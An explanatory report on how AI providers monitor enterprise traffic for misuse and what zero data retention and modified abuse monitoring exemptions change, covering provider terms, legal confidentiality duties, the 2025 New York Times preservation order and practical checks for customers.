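# Abuse monitoring exemptions and zero data retention for enterprise AI customers

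## How AI providers watch for misuse and what an exemption changes

Abuse monitoring is how a company that sells access to AI models checks the prompts its customers send and the outputs they receive for breaches of its usage rules. To do this, the company usually keeps a copy of the prompts and outputs, often for 30 days. This copy and the data derived from it make up the abuse monitoring log. Software goes through the flagged parts, and sometimes an employee or contractor reads some of them, which is usually called human review.

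Many businesses handle material they may not show to outsiders. Microsoft, which sells models through its Azure cloud, offers an exemption to customers who do not want it to store and read their prompts, or who have no right to let it. Exemptions come in two main kinds. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider promises not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing the request, with some stated exceptions. Modified abuse monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring log, or away from human reviewers, but other storage may continue. Neither setting turns off all the checks. An exempt customer is a business with either setting or an equivalent one.

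### Who runs the checks

Up to four parties are involved in a request to an AI model. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The developer may sell access directly or through a hosting cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, which often sells other developers' models too. The business customer builds the model into a product or an internal tool, and the customer's users, such as employees, patients or shoppers, enter the prompts.

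The company that operates the service monitors it for misuse, and this may not be the company that bills the customer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Similarly, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) itself stores any traffic it retains and does not share it with the models' developers. But Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the Claude models in Microsoft Foundry and is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, and according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google is the processor for one and Anthropic for the other, so who can read a customer's prompts can depend on the version used. Below, "provider" means the company that runs the checks.

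### One request, from arrival to deletion

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on an AI provider's model and keeps the default settings. An employee pastes in a claimant's letter and asks for a summary.

The request carries credentials that tie it to the insurer's account, and the provider checks whether that account may use that model. This check is often light. Microsoft, for example, lets any Azure customer use most of the models it sells without registering. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a much stricter check for specialised security models, where approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product. At this stage the provider holds account, billing and usage data. The request may also carry a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual user. OpenAI recommends that customers create it by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) an email address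 or internal ID, so that OpenAI can single out one user without learning who they are.

The next step is a real-time classifier, software that scores a request or output while the provider is processing it and can block it. Microsoft runs one on both the prompt and the output. Customers can partly adjust its thresholds, and it stores no text. OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs a further check, and if the reply fails, the user gets nothing. No person reads the text at this point, but the provider may keep the score for a long time.

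The model then writes its summary and keeps nothing, but the software around it may store data. OpenAI can hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on similar prompts. If the insurer's assistant uses saved conversations or uploaded files, the provider has to store those. Application state is data that a provider stores to make a product feature work. Unlike the abuse monitoring log, which the provider keeps for its own use, application state is for the customer's use, and the customer can delete much of it.

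A copy of the letter and the summary now goes into that log. OpenAI's log may contain prompts, responses and derived data such as classifier results, and OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days by default. Microsoft separates its log by customer resource and stores it in the part of the world where the customer created that resource. AWS retains only traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but it retains all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's strongest models.

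Automated review looks for patterns of misuse. Microsoft's system scores an account by how often classifiers detect harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as when someone repeatedly tries jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A language model may then check a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft does not store what this model processes. Cross-request monitoring examines many requests together, over time or across accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies it with the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works.

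Human review is the exception. At Microsoft it happens when automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Once a manager approves access, authorised employees use secured workstations to retrieve specific requests. For deployments in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there. Under Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Maginative reported in *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* that OpenAI gave access both to authorised employees and to specialised outside contractors under confidentiality terms. Very probably, no one at these companies will ever read the claimant's information, but our insurer cannot promise that.

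If the provider concludes that someone is misusing the model, it acts against the account. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending it. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5 starts with errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Safety identifiers let OpenAI block one user without cutting off the rest of the business. AWS may email questions about how a customer uses Bedrock and may suspend a customer that does not answer, so missing an email can result in a product going offline.

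Data is normally deleted after 30 days, but Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. OpenAI may also keep data longer where the law requires it, or where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

### What an exemption takes out

With modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft drops the stored log and human review but keeps the account check, the real-time filter and enforcement. It may still run automated review on prompts and outputs as they pass through, but it warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. If the automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to agree to human review.

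OpenAI uses the term ZDR slightly differently. Its modified abuse monitoring and its ZDR both keep content out of the abuse monitoring log in the same way. ZDR also changes application state, in that OpenAI ignores any instruction to store a response on its two main text endpoints (an endpoint is an address to which software sends one type of request). A buyer choosing between the two settings is therefore deciding how much the product may store, since the monitoring is the same. Under Anthropic's ZDR, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer, but it may still keep flagged material for up to two years.

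With an exemption, some checks happen earlier, because a provider that cannot reread a request later has to judge it on the spot. For ZDR customers using models it rates as especially dangerous for cybersecurity, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests, and the error can arrive in the middle of a reply. A legitimate security team may therefore find its work interrupted more abruptly than it would without the exemption. An exempt customer that receives a warning also has to explain itself from its own records. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* recommends that customers log their own activity for at least 30 days, exempt or not.

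### Five promises that sound alike

"Your data stays private" can mean at least five things, and a provider can keep one of these promises without keeping another.

The most common commitment is a promise not to train models on customers' data. Under the default settings of OpenAI's API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests), customers have had this promise since March 2023, but OpenAI still logs their prompts for up to 30 days. Google makes a similar promise, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists separate steps that a customer must take before Google stops retaining data.

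A provider that bans human review of a customer's content can still store that content. Under OpenAI's Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. A clinic using this setting would meet a duty not to let outsiders read patient notes, but not a duty to keep outsiders from holding them.

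Providers can still store some data when a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement turns off logging. If a law firm with ZDR uploads contracts through OpenAI's file endpoint, they stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them or they reach a preset expiry date, because files are application state and the endpoint is not eligible for ZDR. Anthropic's batch feature, which processes many requests in one job, retains data for 29 days. ZDR customers can still use it, but Anthropic treats this as their choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. If OpenAI's scanner flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, whatever the customer's settings.

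Requests that leave no application state can still be logged for abuse monitoring. If a publisher uses OpenAI to turn its archive into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, useful for search), OpenAI stores no application state, but by default it keeps the requests in its abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days.

A promise to store data in a chosen region is perhaps the easiest to read too much into. An Australian bank can have OpenAI store its content in Australia, but OpenAI does not offer regional processing there, so the model may run elsewhere. Microsoft's "Global" deployments also fix where data is stored but not where it is processed. On Bedrock, by contrast, when a customer lets AWS route requests between regions, AWS keeps any retained text in the region that processed it. The promise may also cover only part of the data. When Anthropic runs Claude on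 Azure's infrastructure, the prompts and any flagged content stay on Azure, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems. Nor does choosing a region necessarily limit logging. OpenAI requires an approved retention setting for storage outside the United States but not for storage inside it, so it can keep a full 30-day log for a project fixed to the US region.

### From a routine option to a dispute

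When OpenAI replaced pre-launch review of applications with monitoring in 2023, it offered some customers less monitoring in the same announcement. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published on 1 March, announced the end of pre-launch review, which OpenAI credited to better automated monitoring. It also set a default retention period of 30 days for API data, with stricter options for some customers, and ended the use of that data for training unless customers opted in. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, for *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of apps anyway and would now find the bad ones by monitoring their traffic. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the company was open to keeping data for less than 30 days "on a case-by-case basis".

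Microsoft also had a monitoring process by June 2023. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* described a service that stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, with employees reviewing flagged ones and a form for customers who wanted to opt out. In November 2024, Microsoft added review by AI models to its published description of the process. This matters for exempt customers because an AI model can review text as it is processed, without a stored copy.

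By then developers were also publishing safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards a developer says it will apply to models with dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High or Critical for cybersecurity gets additional automated monitoring in the API. A framework may rely on monitoring because the developer's case for selling such a model can depend on detecting and stopping misuse. That case is harder to make for customers whose traffic isn't stored.

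The conflict became public on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had made it a Covered Model, its label for models whose capabilities bring extra retention and access rules, and required 30 days of retention on every platform, even for customers who had ZDR on older models. Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that it requires this because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* that Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of Claude, resisted the requirement.

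OpenAI also wants to detect misuse across related requests, but without requiring data logs as Anthropic does. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI only a limited alert, called a safety signal, without the underlying text. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), from Axios, reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters: somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic, in a risk report that Axios quoted, expected its requirement to be "unpopular with customers" and thought it might lose business, especially if competitors did not follow.

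By November 2026 both companies had changed their positions somewhat. Anthropic was letting eligible customers use its Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) for a limited time, while it built a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI still offered ZDR, but its terms let it declare specific models ineligible for specific customers if it gave them written notice in advance.

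## Establishing what the customer's confidentiality duties require

A provider can withdraw ZDR for a particular model, so a customer needs to know in advance whether it could accept a substitute. The answer depends on the duty behind the customer's request, and "We need zero retention" specifies only a product setting.

A usable requirement specifies the data, the rule or contract clause that protects it, and what it restricts. The restriction may cover storage by the provider, reading by outsiders, or only storage and reading without proper controls. For example, a hospital might start with "we need zero data retention for patient notes" and end up with "the provider must sign a business associate agreement that covers this endpoint", which several settings could meet. Few of the duties below forbid storage outright, and those that do usually come from a contract.

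### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. Law firms worry that a court will treat pasting a document into an AI tool as giving up that confidentiality.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) that documents a finance executive had made with Claude were not protected by privilege or by the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. The executive was charged with securities fraud, and his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff based his ruling partly on Anthropic's privacy policy. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) explains that the policy allowed Anthropic to retain the exchanges, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government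 authorities.

ZDR would probably not have helped Heppner, because Claude is not a lawyer and the FBI seized the documents from his home, where no provider setting could have affected them. The law firm Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Judge Rakoff did not address enterprise tools, but Bloomberg Law's commentary *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that his reasoning extends well beyond consumer services. In a Michigan case, Warner v. Gilbarco, a magistrate judge protected a self-represented litigant's ChatGPT exchanges as work product and rejected the idea that using a software tool gives up that protection.

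Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with Rakoff's result but think he should not have considered the privacy policy at all. They argue that a firm that stores privileged documents in the cloud keeps the privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect confidentiality. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R tells lawyers to take such steps and to vet their technology vendors, and Formal Opinion 512 extends this to generative AI. The law firm Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* recommends enterprise tools whose terms keep inputs in a closed system or allow disclosure only in narrow circumstances, such as under a court order after notice to the user.

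On this reading, lawyers must prevent uncontrolled storage and reading of client information, and a 30-day log under good contract terms is acceptable. But neither ruling settles whether routine human review by a provider would weaken a privilege claim, so a firm has some reason to exclude such review for sensitive matters.

### Health data

The US health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, let a hospital or insurer give patient data to a vendor that signs a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract limiting how the vendor may use and disclose the data. The rule (45 CFR 164.502(e)) expressly covers vendors that maintain data, so it doesn't forbid storage. ZDR doesn't replace the agreement. Under the US health department's guidance, a cloud company is a business associate even when it holds only encrypted data and has no key, and an AI provider that must read a prompt to answer it has much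 more access.

Under two settings, OpenAI lets customers that have signed its BAA process patient data on eligible endpoints even if it retains the data. The private retention setting bars human review, while Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep flagged content and have people read it. OpenAI evidently considers storage and some human review compatible with the BAA.

A provider's conditions can also be stricter than the law. OpenAI's BAA doesn't cover web search with live internet access. It can cover the offline version only if the request comes from a ZDR project inside a ZDR organisation. A clinic that wants to use offline search under the BAA therefore needs ZDR, even if HIPAA doesn't require it.

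### Bank supervision and non-public information

For banks, "non-public information" can mean confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports and other material from a bank's regulator. The Federal Reserve's rule (12 CFR Part 261) restricts who may receive this information. A bank may share it with service providers, including technology companies, that need it for their work and agree in writing to protect it and use it for nothing else. The duty mainly concerns disclosure to outsiders, and a provider with zero data retention still receives the information, so a bank should ask whether the provider has accepted those terms.

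Material non-public information is unpublished information that could move a share price, such as news of a planned merger. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to have written policies to prevent misuse of this information. For this duty, a contractor reading about the merger in a log is a bigger problem than the log being stored.

In their 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, US banking regulators expect banks to vet vendors of all kinds, negotiate suitable contracts with them and monitor them, with more care for critical activities. The guidance does not ban vendors from storing data.

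Banks' requests to Anthropic fit this reading. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated customers have rules about who may see privileged material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and want their own staff to review any flagged content. One industry body involved described its task as defining who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access and when a person may look. These customers accepted a log, provided they controlled it. Anthropic was announcing a product, so this is better evidence of what customers wanted than of what their regulators require.

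### Personal data in Europe

Storage by a provider does not necessarily breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although the claim that it does is common. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, for example, gives the supposed breach as a reason why regulated businesses could not adopt Anthropic's models. The GDPR protects personal data, whether or not it is proprietary, and regulates storage as a form of processing. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so thirty days may be too long for one purpose and reasonable for another.

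A better objection to the abuse monitoring log concerns its purpose. Under Article 28, a processor may handle personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, and a processor that decides the purposes itself counts as a controller, with its own legal responsibilities. A provider keeps the log largely to enforce its own rules. The customer should therefore check whether the data processing agreement lists abuse monitoring among the customer's instructions and, if not, what legal basis the provider relies on. Modified abuse monitoring removes most of this problem, though automated checks may continue.

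OpenAI does not always require zero data retention (ZDR) to store data in Europe. It also accepts modified abuse monitoring, private retention or Safety Retention.

### Trade secrets and vendor notices

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret (18 U.S.C. § 1839), and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers under confidentiality terms, and letting an AI provider keep logs under such terms is not obviously different. But some secrets lose most of their value once an outsider reads them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under mandatory retention, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the secret belongs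 to someone else, the customer's duties depend on the non-disclosure agreement, which may well forbid copies outside the company.

Some contracts require notice of each new data vendor. Anthropic's customers told it that adding a vendor means notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. ZDR may not avoid this, because the GDPR's rule on engaging another processor covers any company that processes the data, however briefly. ZDR does help if a contract covers only vendors that store client data. Buying the model from a cloud provider already on the vendor list can also avoid the notice, provided that provider operates the model itself. This would not work for Claude in Microsoft Foundry where Anthropic is the processor.

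The customer's existing software suppliers can create the same problem. The research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warns that any supplier could switch to a new model overnight, and advises customers to write logging and retention terms into contracts for products that call other companies' models.

### The weakest setting for each duty

The table below assumes a business contract that bars training on customer data. "Default logging" includes the possibility of human review.

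| Duty | What it restricts | Weakest setting likely to satisfy it | When the customer needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege | Uncontrolled storage and reading | Default logging, with confidentiality terms and notice before disclosure | A client or court order limits who may see or hold the documents |
| Health data under a BAA | Use or disclosure outside the agreement | Any setting the signed BAA covers | The provider makes ZDR a condition for a feature |
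| Confidential supervisory information | Disclosure to unapproved outsiders | Default logging, if the provider accepts the regulator's terms | The provider won't accept them; ZDR alone may not cure this |
| Material non-public information | Reading and misuse by outsiders | A setting without human review | The bank's own policy forbids outside copies |
| GDPR | Storage beyond what the purpose needs; processing outside instructions | Default logging, if the agreement covers its purpose and period | The customer cannot justify the log |
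| The customer's own trade secrets | Uncontrolled storage and reading | Default logging, with confidentiality terms | One outside reader could destroy the value |
| Vendor-notice clause | Sharing without notice | Any setting, once the customer has given notice | ZDR avoids notice only if the clause is limited to storage |
| Contract banning third-party storage | Storage by the provider | ZDR, using only features that store nothing | The contract allows no exception for flagged content |

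### The 2025 order to keep deleted logs

Several rows in the table depend on 30-day logs being deleted after 30 days. In 2025 a US court suspended that deletion for a large share of OpenAI's customers, whether or not they were involved in the lawsuit.

The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete, and later found that OpenAI had not answered. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, from then until further order, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy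 law required it.

OpenAI objected at once, arguing in a letter of 14 May 2025 that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. Two days later Wang acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users but declined to change the order. She was concerned that the deleted conversations might differ from the surviving ones, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear of the lawsuit and erase the evidence. At a hearing on 27 May she said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein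 thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. OpenAI does store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, but they were exempt because Wang said at the May hearing that the order did not cover them. API customers using ZDR endpoints were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve, and Wang had told it to stop deleting logs but not to start creating them.

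That protection was probably narrower than a blanket exemption for ZDR customers. It depended on there being no stored data, so it may not have covered files that a ZDR customer had stored through an ineligible endpoint. OpenAI's list also includes no exception for customers with modified abuse monitoring, whose application state can still be stored.

The duty to preserve new data lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), dated 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the news organisations had identified,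 wherever their users were. In late October OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, which dated from April to September.

The plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported, and OpenAI complied after a process meant to remove identifying details. In March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its tools for searching them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT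 Copyright Fight* reported.

The 20 million conversations came from ChatGPT, so they don't show that any business's API prompts reached an opposing party. But a company that promises its clients "deleted after 30 days" is relying on a deadline that a court can extend. It should either add an exception for legal holds or use a setting that keeps no log. ZDR doesn't cover the customer's own records, which an opponent can demand in a lawsuit involving the customer.

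### Theft and accidental exposure

A stored log can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat history and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. These were operating logs rather than abuse monitoring logs, and a provider that encrypts its logs and restricts access is much less likely to make the same mistake. Still, ZDR removes one copy that could leak, and a short retention period limits how much a thief could take at once.

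However, Anthropic says some of the misuse it sees involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A customer that turns off the log under ZDR leaves attackers one less target but may take longer to notice an intruder using its account.

### "But you already keep it in the cloud"

Many businesses that ask for ZDR already store the same contracts and emails with Microsoft or Google. Curl and Kshirsagar note that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's privacy policy, and that courts haven't treated such terms as ending confidentiality. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Google's terms did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government, even though they told users what the company might review. If a bank can keep a document in Microsoft 365 for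 ten years, it is hard to see why its confidentiality duties would forbid an AI provider from holding a paragraph of it for 30 days.

The usual reply is that those clouds store content without routinely reading it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes an expectation that large clouds won't look at customers' data without a warrant, court order or similar legal process, whereas AI companies decide for themselves what counts as unsafe and so what they may open. This is a commentator's expectation, and the clouds' actual terms may allow more access. But default abuse monitoring is meant to examine content, and at some providers people read part of it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 over alleged review of millions of conversations by outside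 companies. The allegation is untested and concerns ChatGPT rather than the API.

The reply is a good reason to remove human review but a weaker reason to forbid storage. A customer that already stores the same documents with a cloud provider can usually meet its duties with modified abuse monitoring, or with encrypted logs that no one at the AI provider may read. Its case for zero data retention is strongest for material that it also keeps out of its ordinary cloud accounts, or that a contract forbids any outside company to hold.

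## What each provider still stores and checks under an exemption

A customer that knows which setting it needs still has to check how the provider defines it. For one of its cybersecurity models, for example, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days but still describes the log as adhering to zero data retention (ZDR) standards for customers with a negotiated contract. Google reasons that the log sits inside the customer's own environment and that Google has no right to have people read it. A bank whose client contract forbids any stored copy would want to know this before relying on the ZDR label.

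The terms to read are those of the company that runs the checks. Five questions get most of what a customer needs out of them:

1. How long does the provider keep its abuse monitoring log by default, and does it log all traffic or only what a classifier flags?
2. What exactly does the exemption remove? It may be all customer content, only human review, or only the log.
3. Which endpoints and features fall outside the exemption?
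4. What does the law require the provider to keep anyway?
5. What happens to flagged content, and to derived data such as classifier scores?

Details about what a provider stores are often in the notes to its documentation. In its table of endpoints, OpenAI lists the application state for its Responses endpoint, one of its two main text endpoints, as "None". But in a note further down, it says it stores response data for that endpoint for at least 30 days by default.

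Providers revise these terms often and mostly don't date them, so a customer relying on a term should save a copy that day. This section describes OpenAI's terms and AWS's retention settings as of late November 2026, AWS's abuse detection rules as of October, and Anthropic's list of eligible features as of early December. Microsoft last revised its privacy document on 3 October 2025. Google Cloud's terms are undated.

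### The default log and what the exemption removes

OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring log for audio transcription or translation, even under the default settings, so a clinic that uses OpenAI only to transcribe dictation would gain little from an exemption. On other endpoints, either exemption keeps the text out of the 30-day log.

Microsoft does not state in its current privacy document how many days it keeps logs for the Azure models it hosts itself. A reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum, gave a maximum of 30 days, but a customer that needs a firm number should get it in writing. Modified abuse monitoring is also less certain to apply to features still in preview, because Microsoft's preview terms reserve the right to store customer data for abuse monitoring and to let authorised employees review flagged material, unless a feature's documentation states otherwise.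 An exempt customer should check the documentation for each preview feature before sending it anything confidential.

In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default. In its developer documentation, however, it says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. Because these descriptions differ, a cautious customer should plan for 30 days of retention.

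Anthropic now calls the exemption for its older models Legacy ZDR. Legacy ZDR's exception for flagged content is much wider than the one in OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms, which covers only certain images and files. If Anthropic wrongly flags a law firm's privileged memo, it could store the memo for two years. The firm should ask whether it can negotiate this, particularly if a client has forbidden outside copies.

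On Amazon Bedrock, customers choose a retention mode, but each model has a minimum. AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale of modes that starts at "none", under which AWS writes nothing to durable storage. Under "default", the model's own policy applies, and under "aws_review", AWS may keep content and have its staff read it. Claude models released before Fable 5 accept "none", and AWS doesn't retain their traffic for monitoring even if the customer has picked a more permissive mode.

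For OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days, and customers need approval to turn this off. A customer that selects "none" without approval gets an error when it calls one of these models.

On Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), a customer's exemption may depend on which contract it signed. For most of Google's own models, Google Cloud may log prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and authorised employees may then read them. This logging applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default.

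Google has stricter rules for models from other developers that it designates "Advanced AI", including OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days, and the exemption it describes needs the model developer's approval. For a customer that can't get an exemption, Bedrock stores less from these OpenAI models than either Google Cloud or OpenAI does, because AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

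xAI, the developer of the Grok models, calls itself SpaceXSI in its current documentation. SpaceXSI's *Security*, last updated on 10 October 2026, sets a default of 30 days for all API requests and responses. Where ZDR is available as a self-service option, a team administrator can turn it on without applying, and it then covers every request the team makes. SpaceXSI advises most customers not to, because ZDR disables a good deal of the product.

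### Features that store data anyway

Every provider must store some data to offer batch jobs or file uploads, but providers differ in what happens when an exempt customer tries to use these features.

Under SpaceXSI's zero data retention, customers can't upload files, run batches or continue a conversation held on SpaceXSI's servers, and they have to delete their stored files before they can turn the setting on. AWS rejects a request to store a response when the data retention mode is "none".

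OpenAI and Anthropic are more permissive. Even with ZDR on, OpenAI may store data on ineligible endpoints, which include saved conversations, batches, fine-tuning and vector stores (searchable indexes of a customer's documents). Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features under Legacy ZDR. One of these features is code execution, in which Claude runs programs in a container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days.

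Anthropic's separate setting for health data does block most ineligible features and returns an error message. Anthropic recommends this setting to organisations that handle patient data and tells them they don't need ZDR as well. A hospital that insists on ZDR instead might have less protection against its own developers' mistakes. Customers without such a block can build their own, for example by routing all requests through a gateway that allows only approved endpoints.

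Some features store data by default. Google's Interactions API keeps conversations so that software can return to them, and Google Cloud stores the prompts and responses unless each request sets "store" to false. Google's Deep Research agent keeps session data for seven days. Customers can't turn this off, though they can delete a session sooner. With some models on Bedrock, data may still be retained for safety review when "store" is false, and the setting only prevents the customer from retrieving it.

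Developers' test pages are easy to overlook. Legacy ZDR doesn't cover anything entered in Anthropic's Console, including its playground, so if an employee pastes in a real contract to test a prompt, the exemption doesn't apply to that text. On Azure's Assistants service, clearing a run in the playground doesn't delete the conversation, which Microsoft keeps until someone explicitly deletes it.

Another small gap involves schemas, the templates customers can give a model to list the fields its answer should contain. Anthropic caches a schema for up to 24 hours after its last use and tells customers not to put patient information in it. OpenAI's terms on data location class schemas as system data, not customer content. Including a patient's name in a field name might do harm, although a generic field name such as "diagnosis" does not.

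### Caches, web searches and outside tools

A provider uses a prompt cache to save intermediate calculations so it doesn't have to repeat them. These calculations aren't readable as text, but they come from the customer's content, so a strict reading of "nothing stored" would prohibit saving them.

Anthropic holds its cache only in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires. OpenAI may keep its cache for up to 24 hours even under ZDR. Customers can set a minimum cache lifetime for GPT-5.6 and later models, but choosing a short one doesn't guarantee early deletion.

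Google Cloud caches data in memory for its Gemini models by default. For models that support durable caching, it also moves some of the derived data to durable storage when memory runs out. Data can stay in either place for up to 24 hours. A customer that can't allow any storage at rest has to turn off durable caching for each project, or ask its account team to turn it off for the whole organisation. A Master Agreement exempts the customer from prompt logging but doesn't change the caching default.

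When a Gemini model uses Google Search, Google stores the search queries and some context for up to three days. Google doesn't associate them with the customer, but a query that mentions a rare disease, a child's age and a small town could identify someone by itself. With Google Maps, Google keeps the prompt, the context and the output for 30 days. Customers can't turn off storage for either, but Google recommends Web Grounding for Enterprise instead of Search for those that need zero data retention.

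Anthropic's web search tool is eligible for Legacy ZDR, but versions from February 2026 onwards filter results by running code, which isn't eligible. Customers have to turn the filtering off to stay covered. A developer who updates the tool but not its settings could take the company's searches outside the exemption without seeing an error.

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude other companies' tools from their retention promises. If an assistant looks up a client in an outside sales database, for example, the database company may keep the query under its own terms. The customer therefore has to read the terms of every outside tool it connects.

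### Images that the law requires providers to keep

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it, and to preserve the reported material for a year. A customer can't opt out of these requirements by contract.

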